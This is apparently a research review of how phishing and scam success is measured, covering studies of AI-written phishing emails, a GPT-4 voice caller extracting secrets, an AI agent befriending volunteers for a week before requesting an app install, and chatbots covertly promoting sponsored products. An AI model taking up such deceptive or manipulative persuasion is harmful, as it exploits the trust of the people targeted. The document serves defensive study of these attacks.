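| Comparison | AI-personalised | Generic, both versions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, with mixed denominators | 10.0% | 3.9% | 2.5 |
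| Everyone, per email sent | 10.0% | 3.3% | 3.0 |
| Everyone, per email delivered | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| Only people with profiles, per email delivered | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people from the same pool. It shows a rise of about 80%, or 4.5 percentage points, rather than a near-tripling.

Generic emails got only 32 clicks in this comparison, so the estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.25 to 2.5, so personalised emails probably did better, but by less than the headline suggests. Against the AI-written generic email alone, the ratio is 1.5, with an interval from just under 1 to 2.4. The experiment can't rule out that a generic AI email on a good topic would have worked as well. Because the topics also differed, even a clear difference would not be due to personal information alone.

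### Why more information did not help

Czybik and colleagues found that people with long profiles clicked on AI-personalised emails less often, although they had expected longer profiles to make the emails more convincing. They split people with profiles into three groups by profile length. Those with short and medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the delivered AI-personalised emails, compared with 6.3% for those with long ones. In the long-profile group, the click rate for the two generic emails combined was 5.5%, so personalisation appears to have added less than one percentage point. The 5.5% comes from ten clicks on 183 emails, with about 90 people for each generic version.

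The paper's explanation is that the model paraphrased more and drifted off topic when it had more material. The evidence for this is weak. For example, the median share of words carried over from the profile into the email was 0.17 for long profiles and 0.18 for the others, a difference that seems too small to halve the click rate. People with many web pages may also get so many conference invitations that they ignore them.

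In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason why extra detail can backfire. They asked 180 US workers for information about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information, from the workplace alone up to a named coworker and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

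Each step up in detail raised the odds of choosing the link by 28%. Francia and colleagues call this "click intention" because nobody had a real link to click, and people in a survey don't have a full inbox or anything to lose. The participants' explanations are probably more useful than the 28%. Details that fitted someone's role and routine made an email more believable, but wrong or vague details made it suspicious, as did requests that would normally come through another channel. A model working from a long and partly mistaken web profile has more chances to include a wrong or vague detail.

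### AI writers against human writers

The handwritten emails at Braunschweig are a better test of AI authorship than either study's generic control. The human writer used the same kind of public information and the same fake senders as the AI, and spent seven minutes per target, five on research and two on writing. The handwritten emails had a click rate of 24.2%, more than twice the AI's 10.4%. Only 99 of them were delivered, but the 95% interval for their click rate is 17% to 34%, well above the AI's.

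This seems to contradict Heiding's finding that the AI matched the experts, but Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that ran on their own hardware, both for privacy and because an attacker might want to avoid commercial services. Their only human writer was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, so the 24.2% partly depends on that person's skill. Heiding's human email, by contrast, was a single text for a whole group. Neither experiment is much evidence about the AI available at the end of 2026, since both used models that are now far behind the best ones.

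Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, announced that its AI-written emails were 31% less effective than those of its human specialists in 2023 and 10% less effective in November 2024, but 24% more effective in March 2025. The trend is plausible given how much models improved over that period. But Hoxhunt built the AI system, employed the human writers and measured the results, and its business benefits if customers think AI phishing is getting more dangerous.

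The relative figures may also make the change sound larger than it is. If the human-written emails had a click rate of 2%, emails that were 24% more effective would have a rate of about 2.5%. That half-point difference would matter to an attacker sending a million emails, but it is much smaller than the 42-point gap between Heiding's AI and control groups.

### A test on older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older people. All were volunteers from a large seniors' community or a seniors' computer club, both in California, and had agreed to take part in a "behavioral study on emails". Each person received one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people clicked.

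Heiding and Lermen report that the emails "compromised" 11% of participants, meaning that these people clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. Nobody gave up a password or any money. The click rate per email was 4.5%, which is the figure to compare with Braunschweig's 10.4%.

According to MediaPost, Reuters reporters used AI models to generate several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people, as a criminal might. This is a sensible way to imitate an attack, but the 4.5% rate therefore reflects human selection as well as the models' writing. Heiding and Lermen point out that people may be more careful than usual when they know they are in an email study and get several messages within a few days.

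The study shows that some older volunteers will click on AI-written phishing. It reports no comparison with human-written emails or younger people, so it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk or whether age makes a difference.

### How the 54% figure spread

Heiding's 101-person experiment produced one of the most widely repeated statistics about AI phishing. The control group's 12% click rate is often treated as a measure of how well people write phishing emails. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary of a security company's report, compares a 54% click rate for emails written by language models with 12% for "human-generated attempts". Tech Newsday's *CrowdStrike's 2025 Global Threat Outlook* does attribute the numbers to a single study, but it also describes the 12% as the rate for "human-written lures".

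Microsoft's summary of its 2025 Digital Defense Report describes the 54% click rate as a "4.5× increase". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones* quotes Microsoft's comparison with "standard attempts", which is closer to what Heiding and colleagues tested, but the headline changes "standard" to "human".

This gets the study's finding backwards. The human experts in the same experiment had a click rate of 54%, so the study found no advantage for AI over people who were trying hard. The researchers adapted the control email from existing spam, so it was human-written in that sense, but it was a weak lure and doesn't show the best that people can do. These passages also leave out how many people took part and that they had signed up to receive targeted emails. The factor of 4.5 is based on three clicks in the control group, and has a rough 95%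 interval of 1.5 to 14.

SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* fairly calls the comparison group "conventional" phishing, but it also repeats a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. That claim comes from an economic model in Heiding's paper. The model multiplies the click rate by the chance that a click leads to a payment and by an assumed $136 per victim, then subtracts costs.

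The experiment measured only the click rate. To estimate how often a click leads to a payment, Heiding and colleagues used conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from ordinary online marketing. After allowing for a US wage, their fully automated attacker loses $11 an hour at the lowest rate, but makes $66 at the middle rate and $310 at the highest. Whether AI phishing is profitable in this scenario therefore depends on a conversion rate that the study didn't measure.

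The model also uses the same conversion rate for all four types of email, but someone who clicks to read about a research post may be much less willing to enter card details than someone who clicks to book a $320 workshop.

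## Credential entry and other acts of disclosure

Heiding, Czybik and their colleagues did not measure anything after the click. A study that puts a fake login page behind the link can also record who enters a username and password. Many researchers prefer this measure because a password is usually what the attacker wants, and because it excludes people who click from curiosity and then close the page. It also excludes most security scanners, which rarely fill in forms.

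Far fewer recipients submit a password than click. In simulations by the security company Fortra, 5.42% of recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) reports a sample of 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. Dividing the two rates implies that 37% of clickers submitted a password, but as with Hydari's university logs, the rates may not cover the same campaigns. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* also counts opened attachments, so some campaigns may have had no login page.

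### Why one company dropped the click rate

In Yahoo's *Phishing Test Click-Rate Metrics* (2021), Josh Schwartz, a director in the company's security team, explains why he stopped reporting clicks. He thinks a click rate measures how good the email marketing was. People follow links all day as part of their jobs, so he thinks training them not to is futile. A click alone rarely does damage on a computer with up-to-date software, and the attacks his team saw most often tried to capture logins or change payment details.

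All of the team's simulated emails therefore lead to a fake single sign-on page, the kind of page that opens many company systems with one password. The team tries to get as many clicks as it can, as an attacker would, and then calculates two rates:

- **Credential capture rate:** people who entered credentials, divided by people who reached the page.
- **Susceptibility rate:** people who entered credentials, divided by emails sent.

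Schwartz expects the capture rate to come out above 50% in many organisations, and the susceptibility rate to fall between 0 and 20%.

The capture rate can be lower for an email that gets more people to enter a password. Suppose one email brings 20 people to the page and 10 of them enter a password, while another brings 50 people and 15 do. The second email's capture rate is 30%, compared with 50% for the first, even though five more people entered a password. The susceptibility rate is safer for comparing emails.

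Schwartz's argument depends on which attacks threaten an organisation. Clicks still matter for drive-by downloads, and counting submitted passwords would miss an employee who changes a supplier's bank details on request, one of the attacks he worries about. He suggests that organisations identify the attacks that matter to them and measure the action those attacks require, such as replying with specific information or downloading software.

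### Clicks and passwords side by side

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports both stages for a test of AI-written phishing at a large public university. Lateral phishing comes from a hijacked account inside the organisation, so the simulated emails used internal senders and bypassed the spam filter.

The 9,129 recipients included faculty, administrators and student workers, and each got one of six emails. OpenAI's GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three, using the same three prompts. One pair of emails appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and asked for information about professional development. Another pair, from a university address, offered reservations for solar eclipse glasses. The third pair were job offers from an employee the recipient didn't know. The researchers lightly edited the human emails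 to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency, so the two sets were much more closely matched than in Heiding's test of personalised emails against softened spam.

| Email | Writer | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% | 49% |
| Supervisor | AI | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% | 52% |
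| Eclipse glasses | Human | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Eclipse glasses | AI | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Job offer | AI | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% | 19% |

In two of the three pairs, the email that drew more clicks led to fewer data entries. The human supervisor email drew slightly more clicks but slightly fewer passwords than the AI version, while the human job offer drew slightly fewer clicks but slightly more entries. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the job offers are only four entries apart. The AI's eclipse email did significantly better than the human one on both measures. But each writer produced only one eclipse email, so the result compares two particular texts and can't show whether GPT-4 would do better again with a different pair, even with thousands of recipients.

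The choice of measure could change the headline drawn from the pooled results. Bethany and colleagues mark the AI's overall lead in clicks (12.2% against 10.9%) as significant and its lead in data entry (5.4% against 4.8%) as not significant, so a reader could report either that AI writes better phishing emails or that there is no significant difference, depending on the measure. The evidence for the lead in clicks is weaker than the paper's label suggests, though. The test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test, and the lead disappears when the eclipse emails are left out.

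The choice of measure matters more for comparing topics. The topics rank in the same order by clicks and by passwords entered, but the gaps between them are wider for passwords. The supervisor emails drew 4.6 times as many clicks per recipient as the job offers, and ten times as many passwords. About half the people who clicked on a supervisor's request went on to enter data, compared with 23% for the job offers. Comparing the two lures by clicks alone would therefore underestimate the relative danger of the supervisor emails by more than half.

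The ranking of employee groups can also depend on whether clicks or data entry are counted. Human resources and payroll staff had the highest click rate of the nine job categories (14.3%) and the lowest rate of data entry (2.4%). Those rates represent only six clicks and one entry among 42 people, too few to conclude much about such staff in general. Supervisors, a larger group, showed a similar pattern. They clicked on the supervisor email almost as often as other employees did (19.0% compared with 22.0%), but only 6.5% of them entered data, compared with 11.7% of the others.

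### Real and invented passwords

The university's platform logged that someone had entered data but not what they typed. Most studies do the same to protect privacy, so a made-up password counts as a success for the attacker, as it did in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large company study, acknowledges that its count of dangerous actions may be too high for this reason.

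Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and the answers suggest that many had believed the email. On average, respondents rated their agreement that the internal address had influenced their trust at 4.77 out of 5. But only 34 people replied, and anyone who had entered made-up data would have had little reason to fill in a survey about being fooled.

False entries can distort a comparison as well as a total. In a hypothetical study, 5% of people enter something after a convincing email and 3% after a crude one, but 5% of the first group's entries and 40% of the second group's are false. The rates of genuine entry are then 4.75% and 1.8%, so the convincing email is 2.6 times as effective, although the logged ratio is only 1.7. Crude emails may well attract more joke entries, so unchecked counts could understate the advantage of good writing.

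An early experiment, *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), avoided the problem by checking each password against Indiana University's login service without storing it. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to students aged 18 to 24 at the university. They collected information about friendships from social networking sites and used it to make one group's emails appear to come from a friend. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The link led to a site clearly outside the university's domain, and only a valid university username and password counted as a success.

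| Apparent sender | Gave a valid login | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 349 of 487 | 72% | 68–76% |
| Stranger | 15 of 94 | 16% | 9–23% |

A friend's name made the attack about 4.5 times as successful. The control group was small, so the exact ratio is uncertain (the rough 95% interval is 2.8 to 7.2), but the effect is far too large to be chance. Jagatic and colleagues chose targets partly by how much information the students had made public, so the 72% rate doesn't describe students in general.

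The fake site told students who had logged in that the server was overloaded and asked them to try again later. Some tried again more than 80 times. Counting every submission, as some click studies count repeat clicks, would have given these students a lot of weight.

### The page, the browser and the password manager

Even when every password entered is real, the rate of credential entry depends on more than the message. A convincing email can link to a badly copied page that puts people off. A browser may warn visitors or block the page. A password manager fills in a saved password only on the site it belongs to, so it leaves the box empty on a fake page, and the user has to look up the password or stop and wonder why.

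Yahoo (2021) reported that credential capture in its simulations had fallen steeply over a couple of years, while the number of active password manager accounts had grown even faster. The company had also been running training and communications, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. If password managers caused most of the decline, Yahoo became safer without its staff getting any better at spotting a phishing email. The trend is therefore not evidence that phishing emails had become less persuasive.

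Credential entry can also rise sharply between tests. Caltech's *Phishing Alert* told users that more than 1,000 of them had entered credentials in the university's latest simulation, 260% more than in a test in early 2025. As with click rates, a different lure may explain much of the increase, and the fake page or the number of recipients may also have changed.

The simplest remedy when comparing AI and human writing is to send both groups to the same page. Suppose two emails would get passwords from 10% and 5% of recipients, but password managers stop half of the entries in each group. The recorded rates would be 5% and 2.5%, so the ratio would still be two, but the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5. An organisation without password managers would therefore underestimate its own added risk if it used the smaller gap.

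Simulations can miss defences as well. The 2007 journal version of *Social Phishing* notes that a browser toolbar that warns about fake sites might have let many of the students detect the attack. It also mentions a protected way of entering passwords that would have alerted victims of a real attack but not the students, because the experiment let them log in to the university's genuine server.

The value of a captured password also depends on the login system. With two-factor login, the attacker also needs something like a code from the user's phone, so the password alone may be useless. But a fake page can ask for the code as well, and an attacker who uses it immediately may still get in. WebAuthn, a login standard tied to the genuine site's address, is much harder to defeat this way because the user has no secret to type. NHIMG's *Phishing prevention still depends on identity and user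 context* adds that a reused password can open other accounts, especially where the second factor is missing or inconsistently enforced. A 5% rate of credential entry could therefore mean many compromised accounts in one organisation and almost none in another.

### Secrets given over the phone

Scam callers usually ask for information outright, so researchers can count disclosures without a link or a web page. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made automated calls to the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff and faculty who didn't know about the study. The study predates today's language models and used recorded messages about tax or pay. People who pressed 1 to continue were asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number.

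The system recorded only whether someone pressed a digit, and 148 people did. After being told the call was part of a study, 37 of them said the scam hadn't convinced them, and a few said they had entered false numbers. Tu and colleagues subtracted these 37 and called the other 111 "possibly tricked". Only 35 people said outright that they had been convinced. The success rate is therefore 4.9%, 3.7% or 1.2%, depending on the count used.

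The middle figure is a reasonable compromise, but the true number could be higher or lower. Some of the 111 hung up before the survey and may have typed nonsense. Some of the 37 may have been too embarrassed to admit being fooled. After the Indiana experiment, students and others left 440 comments on the project's blog, and none of the commenters admitted falling for the email.

The choice of measure also affects which call looks most dangerous. Two groups of 300 heard the same message about withheld pay, but one group's phones also displayed the name of a plausible university department. With the name, 35 people entered digits, compared with 30 without it. The "possibly tricked" counts were 31 and 21, which makes the name look much more useful to a scammer. But only 7 people who saw the name said they were convinced, compared with 8 who didn't see it. These numbers are too small to settle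 whether the name helped.

An AI caller got a much higher disclosure rate from people playing a role. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) recruited 240 people online to act as a secretary at an invented company. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) Each participant received a sheet of company information and took three calls from a system built on GPT-4, without knowing that the caller was an AI. One of the three callers asked for made-up information that a secretary should keep private: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login or the secretary's Social Security number.

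Overall, 124 participants (52%) disclosed the information. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand:

| Instructions | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company has suffered phone scams and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

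Disclosure also depended on the secret. The chief executive's number was the easiest to get (61%), followed by the Social Security number (50%) and the login (44%).

Role-playing let the researchers check every answer, because they had invented the secrets. Three people deliberately gave false information, and the study correctly counted them as failures for the attacker. That low number may not carry over to real calls, since people with nothing of their own to protect have little reason to lie. They also have little reason to be careful. One participant gave the AI the chief executive's direct number, but commented that their real employer never gives out that kind of information. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that their rates can't be applied directly to the real world. The experiment also had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether an AI is better than a person at getting people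 to disclose information.

The AI's 52% is not directly comparable with the 4.9% for recorded calls at Arizona State, because the two rates have different denominators. The Arizona rate counts all 3,000 calls, most of which went to voicemail, whereas the role-playing study excluded people who let an answering machine pick up. Among the 256 people in Arizona who pressed 1 to continue, 58% went on to enter digits, so the choice of denominator can make the older system look either far worse than the AI or slightly better.

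Some studies of AI scam calls don't measure disclosure, so a high score in them doesn't mean that anyone gave anything away. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people the opening seconds of human and synthetic scam calls to study how they perceived the voices. The clips contained no requests. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested whether an AI agent could carry out the actions a scam requires, but not whether it could persuade the victim.

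### Compliance after a week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a close relationship by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. A request made at the start of a study would not test the effect of that relationship. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, therefore had volunteers chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days before either partner asked for anything.

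The volunteers came from a university community and its networks, and believed they were joining a study of how people form relationships online. Each talked with a trained member of the university's staff and with an AI agent, which mostly ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers spoke as themselves, but had instructions to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Nobody told them about the AI until the end. The conversations were platonic, and on the seventh day each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

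The AI succeeded with about ten of the 22 people who finished (46%), and the human partners with about four (18%). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give a p-value only for the trust questionnaires, where the AI also scored higher (p = 0.007). Every volunteer received both requests, so the right test is a paired one, and its result depends on how many people complied with both. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact paired test gives p = 0.03. If even one of them refused the AI, p rises to 0.07.

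The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other, a common problem when comparing writers who use different lures. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would be 31% and 13%.

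The result is some evidence that an AI can keep up a relationship for a week with a real person who thinks they are talking to a human, and then get that person to do something small. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. But installing a free app for a friendly contact in a university study carries little apparent risk, and Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates don't predict financial loss. Their interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations point to another difference from real scams, where the workers who earn the victim's trust often hand the victim over to senior specialists before the serious requests for money begin.

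## Reporting as a measure of success

Counts of clicks and entered passwords measure failures and miss employees who recognise a phishing email and warn the security team, so many organisations also track the report rate. People can both click and report, or do neither, so the report rate is not simply the reverse of the click rate.

### Four outcomes for each email

| | Reported | Not reported |
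|---|---|---|
| **Did not click** | Safe handling: the recipient is unharmed and the security team has a warning | The recipient is unharmed, but colleagues get no warning |
| **Clicked** | The attacker may have a password, but the security team can respond | The attacker may have a password and nobody knows |

The click rate and the report rate are not enough to calculate the safe handling rate, which is the share of emails that people report without clicking. In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.47% of emails and reported 5.62%. Their safe handling rate could be anywhere from zero, if they had clicked on every email they reported, to 5.62%, if they had clicked on none of them. Whatever the overlap, more than 80% of the emails were neither clicked nor reported.

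Clicking and reporting can also rise together. In the model that gave the 7.1-point estimate mentioned earlier, clicking on one simulated email and seeing the training page also raised the chance of handling the next one safely by 0.8 percentage points. Both figures are averages, so some people may have become more careful while others became less so. A manager who tracked only reports would conclude that the programme was working, when clicks alone would suggest the opposite.

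Combining the two rates into one score can make the result depend heavily on one person when groups are small. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (Gamisch and Pöhn, 2023) uses a "resilience factor", the report rate divided by the rate of data entry, to compare three kinds of training at a firm of about 100 people. The group that attended an online session scored 9.0, and the group that got only a circular email scored 1.6. The percentages imply that each group had about 28 people. In the online group, ten reported the test email and one entered data. If one more person had entered data, the score would have been about 5, and if nobody had, it would have been undefined.

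### Employees as a detection system

*Phishing in Organizations*, the large company study mentioned earlier, tested whether employees' reports can protect a whole organisation. Daniele Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich worked with a logistics, finance, transport and IT services company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees and added a report button to their email program.

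| Action | Simulated emails | Share of the 117,864 sent | Employees who did it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 6,680 | 5.7% | 32% |
| Dangerous action | 4,885 | 4.1% | 25% |
| Report | 11,035 | 9.4% | 29% (counting reports of any email) |

A dangerous action meant submitting credentials or enabling macros, small programs inside an attached document that can install malicious software.

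These rates depend on how the company set up the test. Two thirds of the employees saw a warning above each simulated email. They clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, compared with about 10% for employees who saw no warning. The warnings may have prompted reports too, so a company without them might not see a 9.4% report rate. Report rates also varied by lure, from about 6% for one email to 17% for another. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails, while people who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff, reported 7.6%.

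About 10% of reports arrived within 5 minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, with one inside five minutes "with high probability". The five-minute estimate is too optimistic for an average lure. At the study's overall report rate, and assuming that people act independently, the chance of at least one report is about 61% within five minutes and about 95% within half an hour. The company also sent its emails at random times, so the researchers had to infer how staff would respond to a mass mailing.

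Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. The 68% appears to include reports of the simulated emails, which were correct by definition. Of the 7,191 real emails that staff reported, 3,531 (49%) were harmless and 2,371 (33%) were spam or unwanted newsletters. The remaining 18% or so were malicious.

Even so, the system was useful and took little work to run. Software sorted most of the reports from the more than 21,000 employees who had the button, leaving about 1.5 emails a day for the IT department. In the last five months, reports led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns, which had sent 28,830 emails to the company. Staff kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study. Those who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit because the other group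 included people who had only ever reported harmless emails.

Among people who performed a dangerous action and didn't then see a training page, only 6% reported the email immediately. The report form had a box to tick if they had opened the link or attachment, but in 13% of reports of simulated emails, the person ticked it without having done so. This makes the box a poor way to count people who clicked and then reported.

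The company didn't record which emails people opened, so a low report rate could mean that few people read the email. It also didn't check whether passwords were real. Three of the eight emails carried attachments, and for these the company could detect only whether people enabled macros. Lain and colleagues therefore set the number of clicks on attachments equal to the number of dangerous actions. This understates clicks and inflates the share of clicks that led to a dangerous action, which they put at 73%.

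### False alarms

A high report rate can mean that staff have good judgement or that they are suspicious of everything. A phishing simulation can't distinguish the two because all of its emails are phishing tests, so someone who reported every email they received would get a perfect score.

*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that staff at a bank with about 60,000 employees reported between January 2022 and April 2023.

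| Verdict on the reported email | All reports | Without simulated emails |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 34.8% | 45% |
| Malicious | 26.1% | 34% |
| Simulated phishing | 23.4% | – |
| No direct threat, but best not to reply | 13.3% | 17% |
| Needs further investigation | 2.5% | 3% |

Nearly half of the reports of real emails were therefore false alarms, much as at the ETH company. By Doing and colleagues' definition, most emails in the smallest category ended up there because the report lacked the information needed to classify them. They nevertheless suggest that this category contains threats that employees caught and automatic tools missed.

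False alarms cause delays. The bank's system moved reported emails to the bin, so an employee who had reported a genuine request had to wait for the verdict and then retrieve it. Many of these mistakes were understandable. One genuine email gave staff 60 minutes to change an expired password and caused a spike in reports. Time pressure was more common in the harmless emails that staff reported (80%) than in the malicious ones (72%).

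Reports of harmless emails rose around the time of the bank's online training and after a large wave of simulated phishing, but reports of malicious emails did not rise after the simulations. This suggests that the simulations made staff more willing to report emails without making them better at recognising phishing, although the number of real attacks also changes from week to week.

The 45% is a share of reports, so it doesn't show how often staff mistake a legitimate email for phishing. If each employee received 20 legitimate emails per working day, the bank's staff would have reported about one in 20,000 of them. The share of real phishing emails that staff reported is also unknown, because nobody counted the ones that went unreported.

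### Separating judgement from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "suspicious". It assumes that every email produces some level of suspicion, that phishing emails produce more on average, and that a person reports an email when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate *H* (the share of phishing emails reported) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of legitimate emails reported):

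**ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means more readiness to report. In an invented example, three groups each see 100 phishing emails and 100 legitimate ones:

| Group | Phishing reported | Legitimate reported | d′ | c |
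|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 93 | 69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

A and B distinguish phishing from legitimate messages equally well, and C does so much worse. But judged by phishing reports alone, B and C look equally good and A looks the worst.

The ratio of false alarms to correct reports also depends on how many of the emails are phishing. If only one email in 100 were phishing, group A would send about 19 false alarms for every correct report. A test with equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails would understate the work of checking false alarms.

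Interventions can change how readily people report something without improving their ability to recognize it. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), visual aids changed how much of a text participants marked as biased but didn't clearly improve their ability to tell biased words from unbiased ones. Phishing training could have the same effect, and a study would need to include legitimate emails to detect it.

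### An attack on fifty people

Suppose an attacker sends one email to 50 people, who act independently and have the university's average rates of reporting and credential entry.

- **At least one report:** 1 − (1 − 0.0562)⁵⁰ ≈ 94%
- **At least one credential entry:** 1 − (1 − 0.0299)⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

The organisation will therefore probably get a warning and lose a password in the same attack, although the earlier doubts about which emails the 2.99% covers apply here too. If the warning comes first, the security team may be able to delete the email from other inboxes or block the fake page before anyone enters a password. Otherwise, the attacker may already have logged in. Even if reports and passwords arrived equally quickly, a password would come first about a third of the time.

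The 94% also includes reports that arrive much too late. Applying the reporting speeds from the ETH study to the university's report rate gives a rough timetable:

| Time since the email arrived | Share of all reports received | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | 20% | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 30–40% | 57–68% |
| No limit | 100% | 94% |

If the report rate rose to 10% and reporting speed stayed the same, the chance of a report within five minutes would rise from 25% to 39%. If the rate stayed at 5.62% but half of the reports arrived within five minutes, that chance would rise to 76%. The time to the first report is therefore a better guide to harm than the average report rate, provided that the security team acts promptly on the report. In the Maryland study, most of the victims had clicked before the campus warnings came.

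A more informative result would be the number of passwords entered before the first report, or before the security team blocked the page. Any platform that records the time of each event could provide the first count.

Both probabilities assume that reports are independent, which makes them too high if some lures are much more obvious than others. Suppose half of all lures have a 1% report rate and the other half about 10%, so that the average is still 5.62%. The chance of at least one report from 50 people is then about 40% for the first kind and over 99% for the second, so the average chance is 70% rather than 94%.

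Some people also report much more often than others. University employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for everyone else. This doesn't affect the calculation if the attacker picks 50 people at random from a large workforce. But an attack on one team might reach no regular reporters, and if each person has a 4.11% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of 50 people reports falls to 88%.

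### Noticing and resisting AI persuasion

The target of a persuasive chatbot can notice the attempt, leave the conversation or flag it to someone. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers measured noticing. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, while others talked to a chatbot:

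| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoted them and tried to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought the chatbot had promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored. Most participants noticed no bias, which counted as a score of zero. Only 22.3% noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books without a label, and 14.6% when it tried to hide the promotion. The published figures imply that about 10% reported bias even when the descriptions were neutral. This is a useful baseline but not a true false-alarm rate, because the chatbot still listed sponsored books first.

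The warning and labels nearly doubled detection accuracy but had little apparent effect on choices. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (the rough 95% interval runs from a 12.5-point fall to a 1-point rise). The two groups also came from experiments about two weeks apart. Some participants may have seen the label and still wanted to read the sponsored book.

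Without labels, the chatbot sold more sponsored books when it made no attempt to hide the promotion, even though more people noticed it. A high detection rate therefore doesn't prove that persuasion failed, just as a high report rate doesn't prove that nobody clicked.

Telling people exactly what a chatbot is trying to do seems to reduce its influence more than labelling its content as AI-generated. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. The label added little information, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including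 the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

This is good evidence that awareness of persuasive intent can reduce persuasion, although it doesn't show what happens when people notice the attempt for themselves. Everyone had to complete two rounds of chat and could continue for up to six. Participants who had seen the instructions wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 compared with 3.0) and argued back more, so a short conversation would have been a poor sign of resistance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot.

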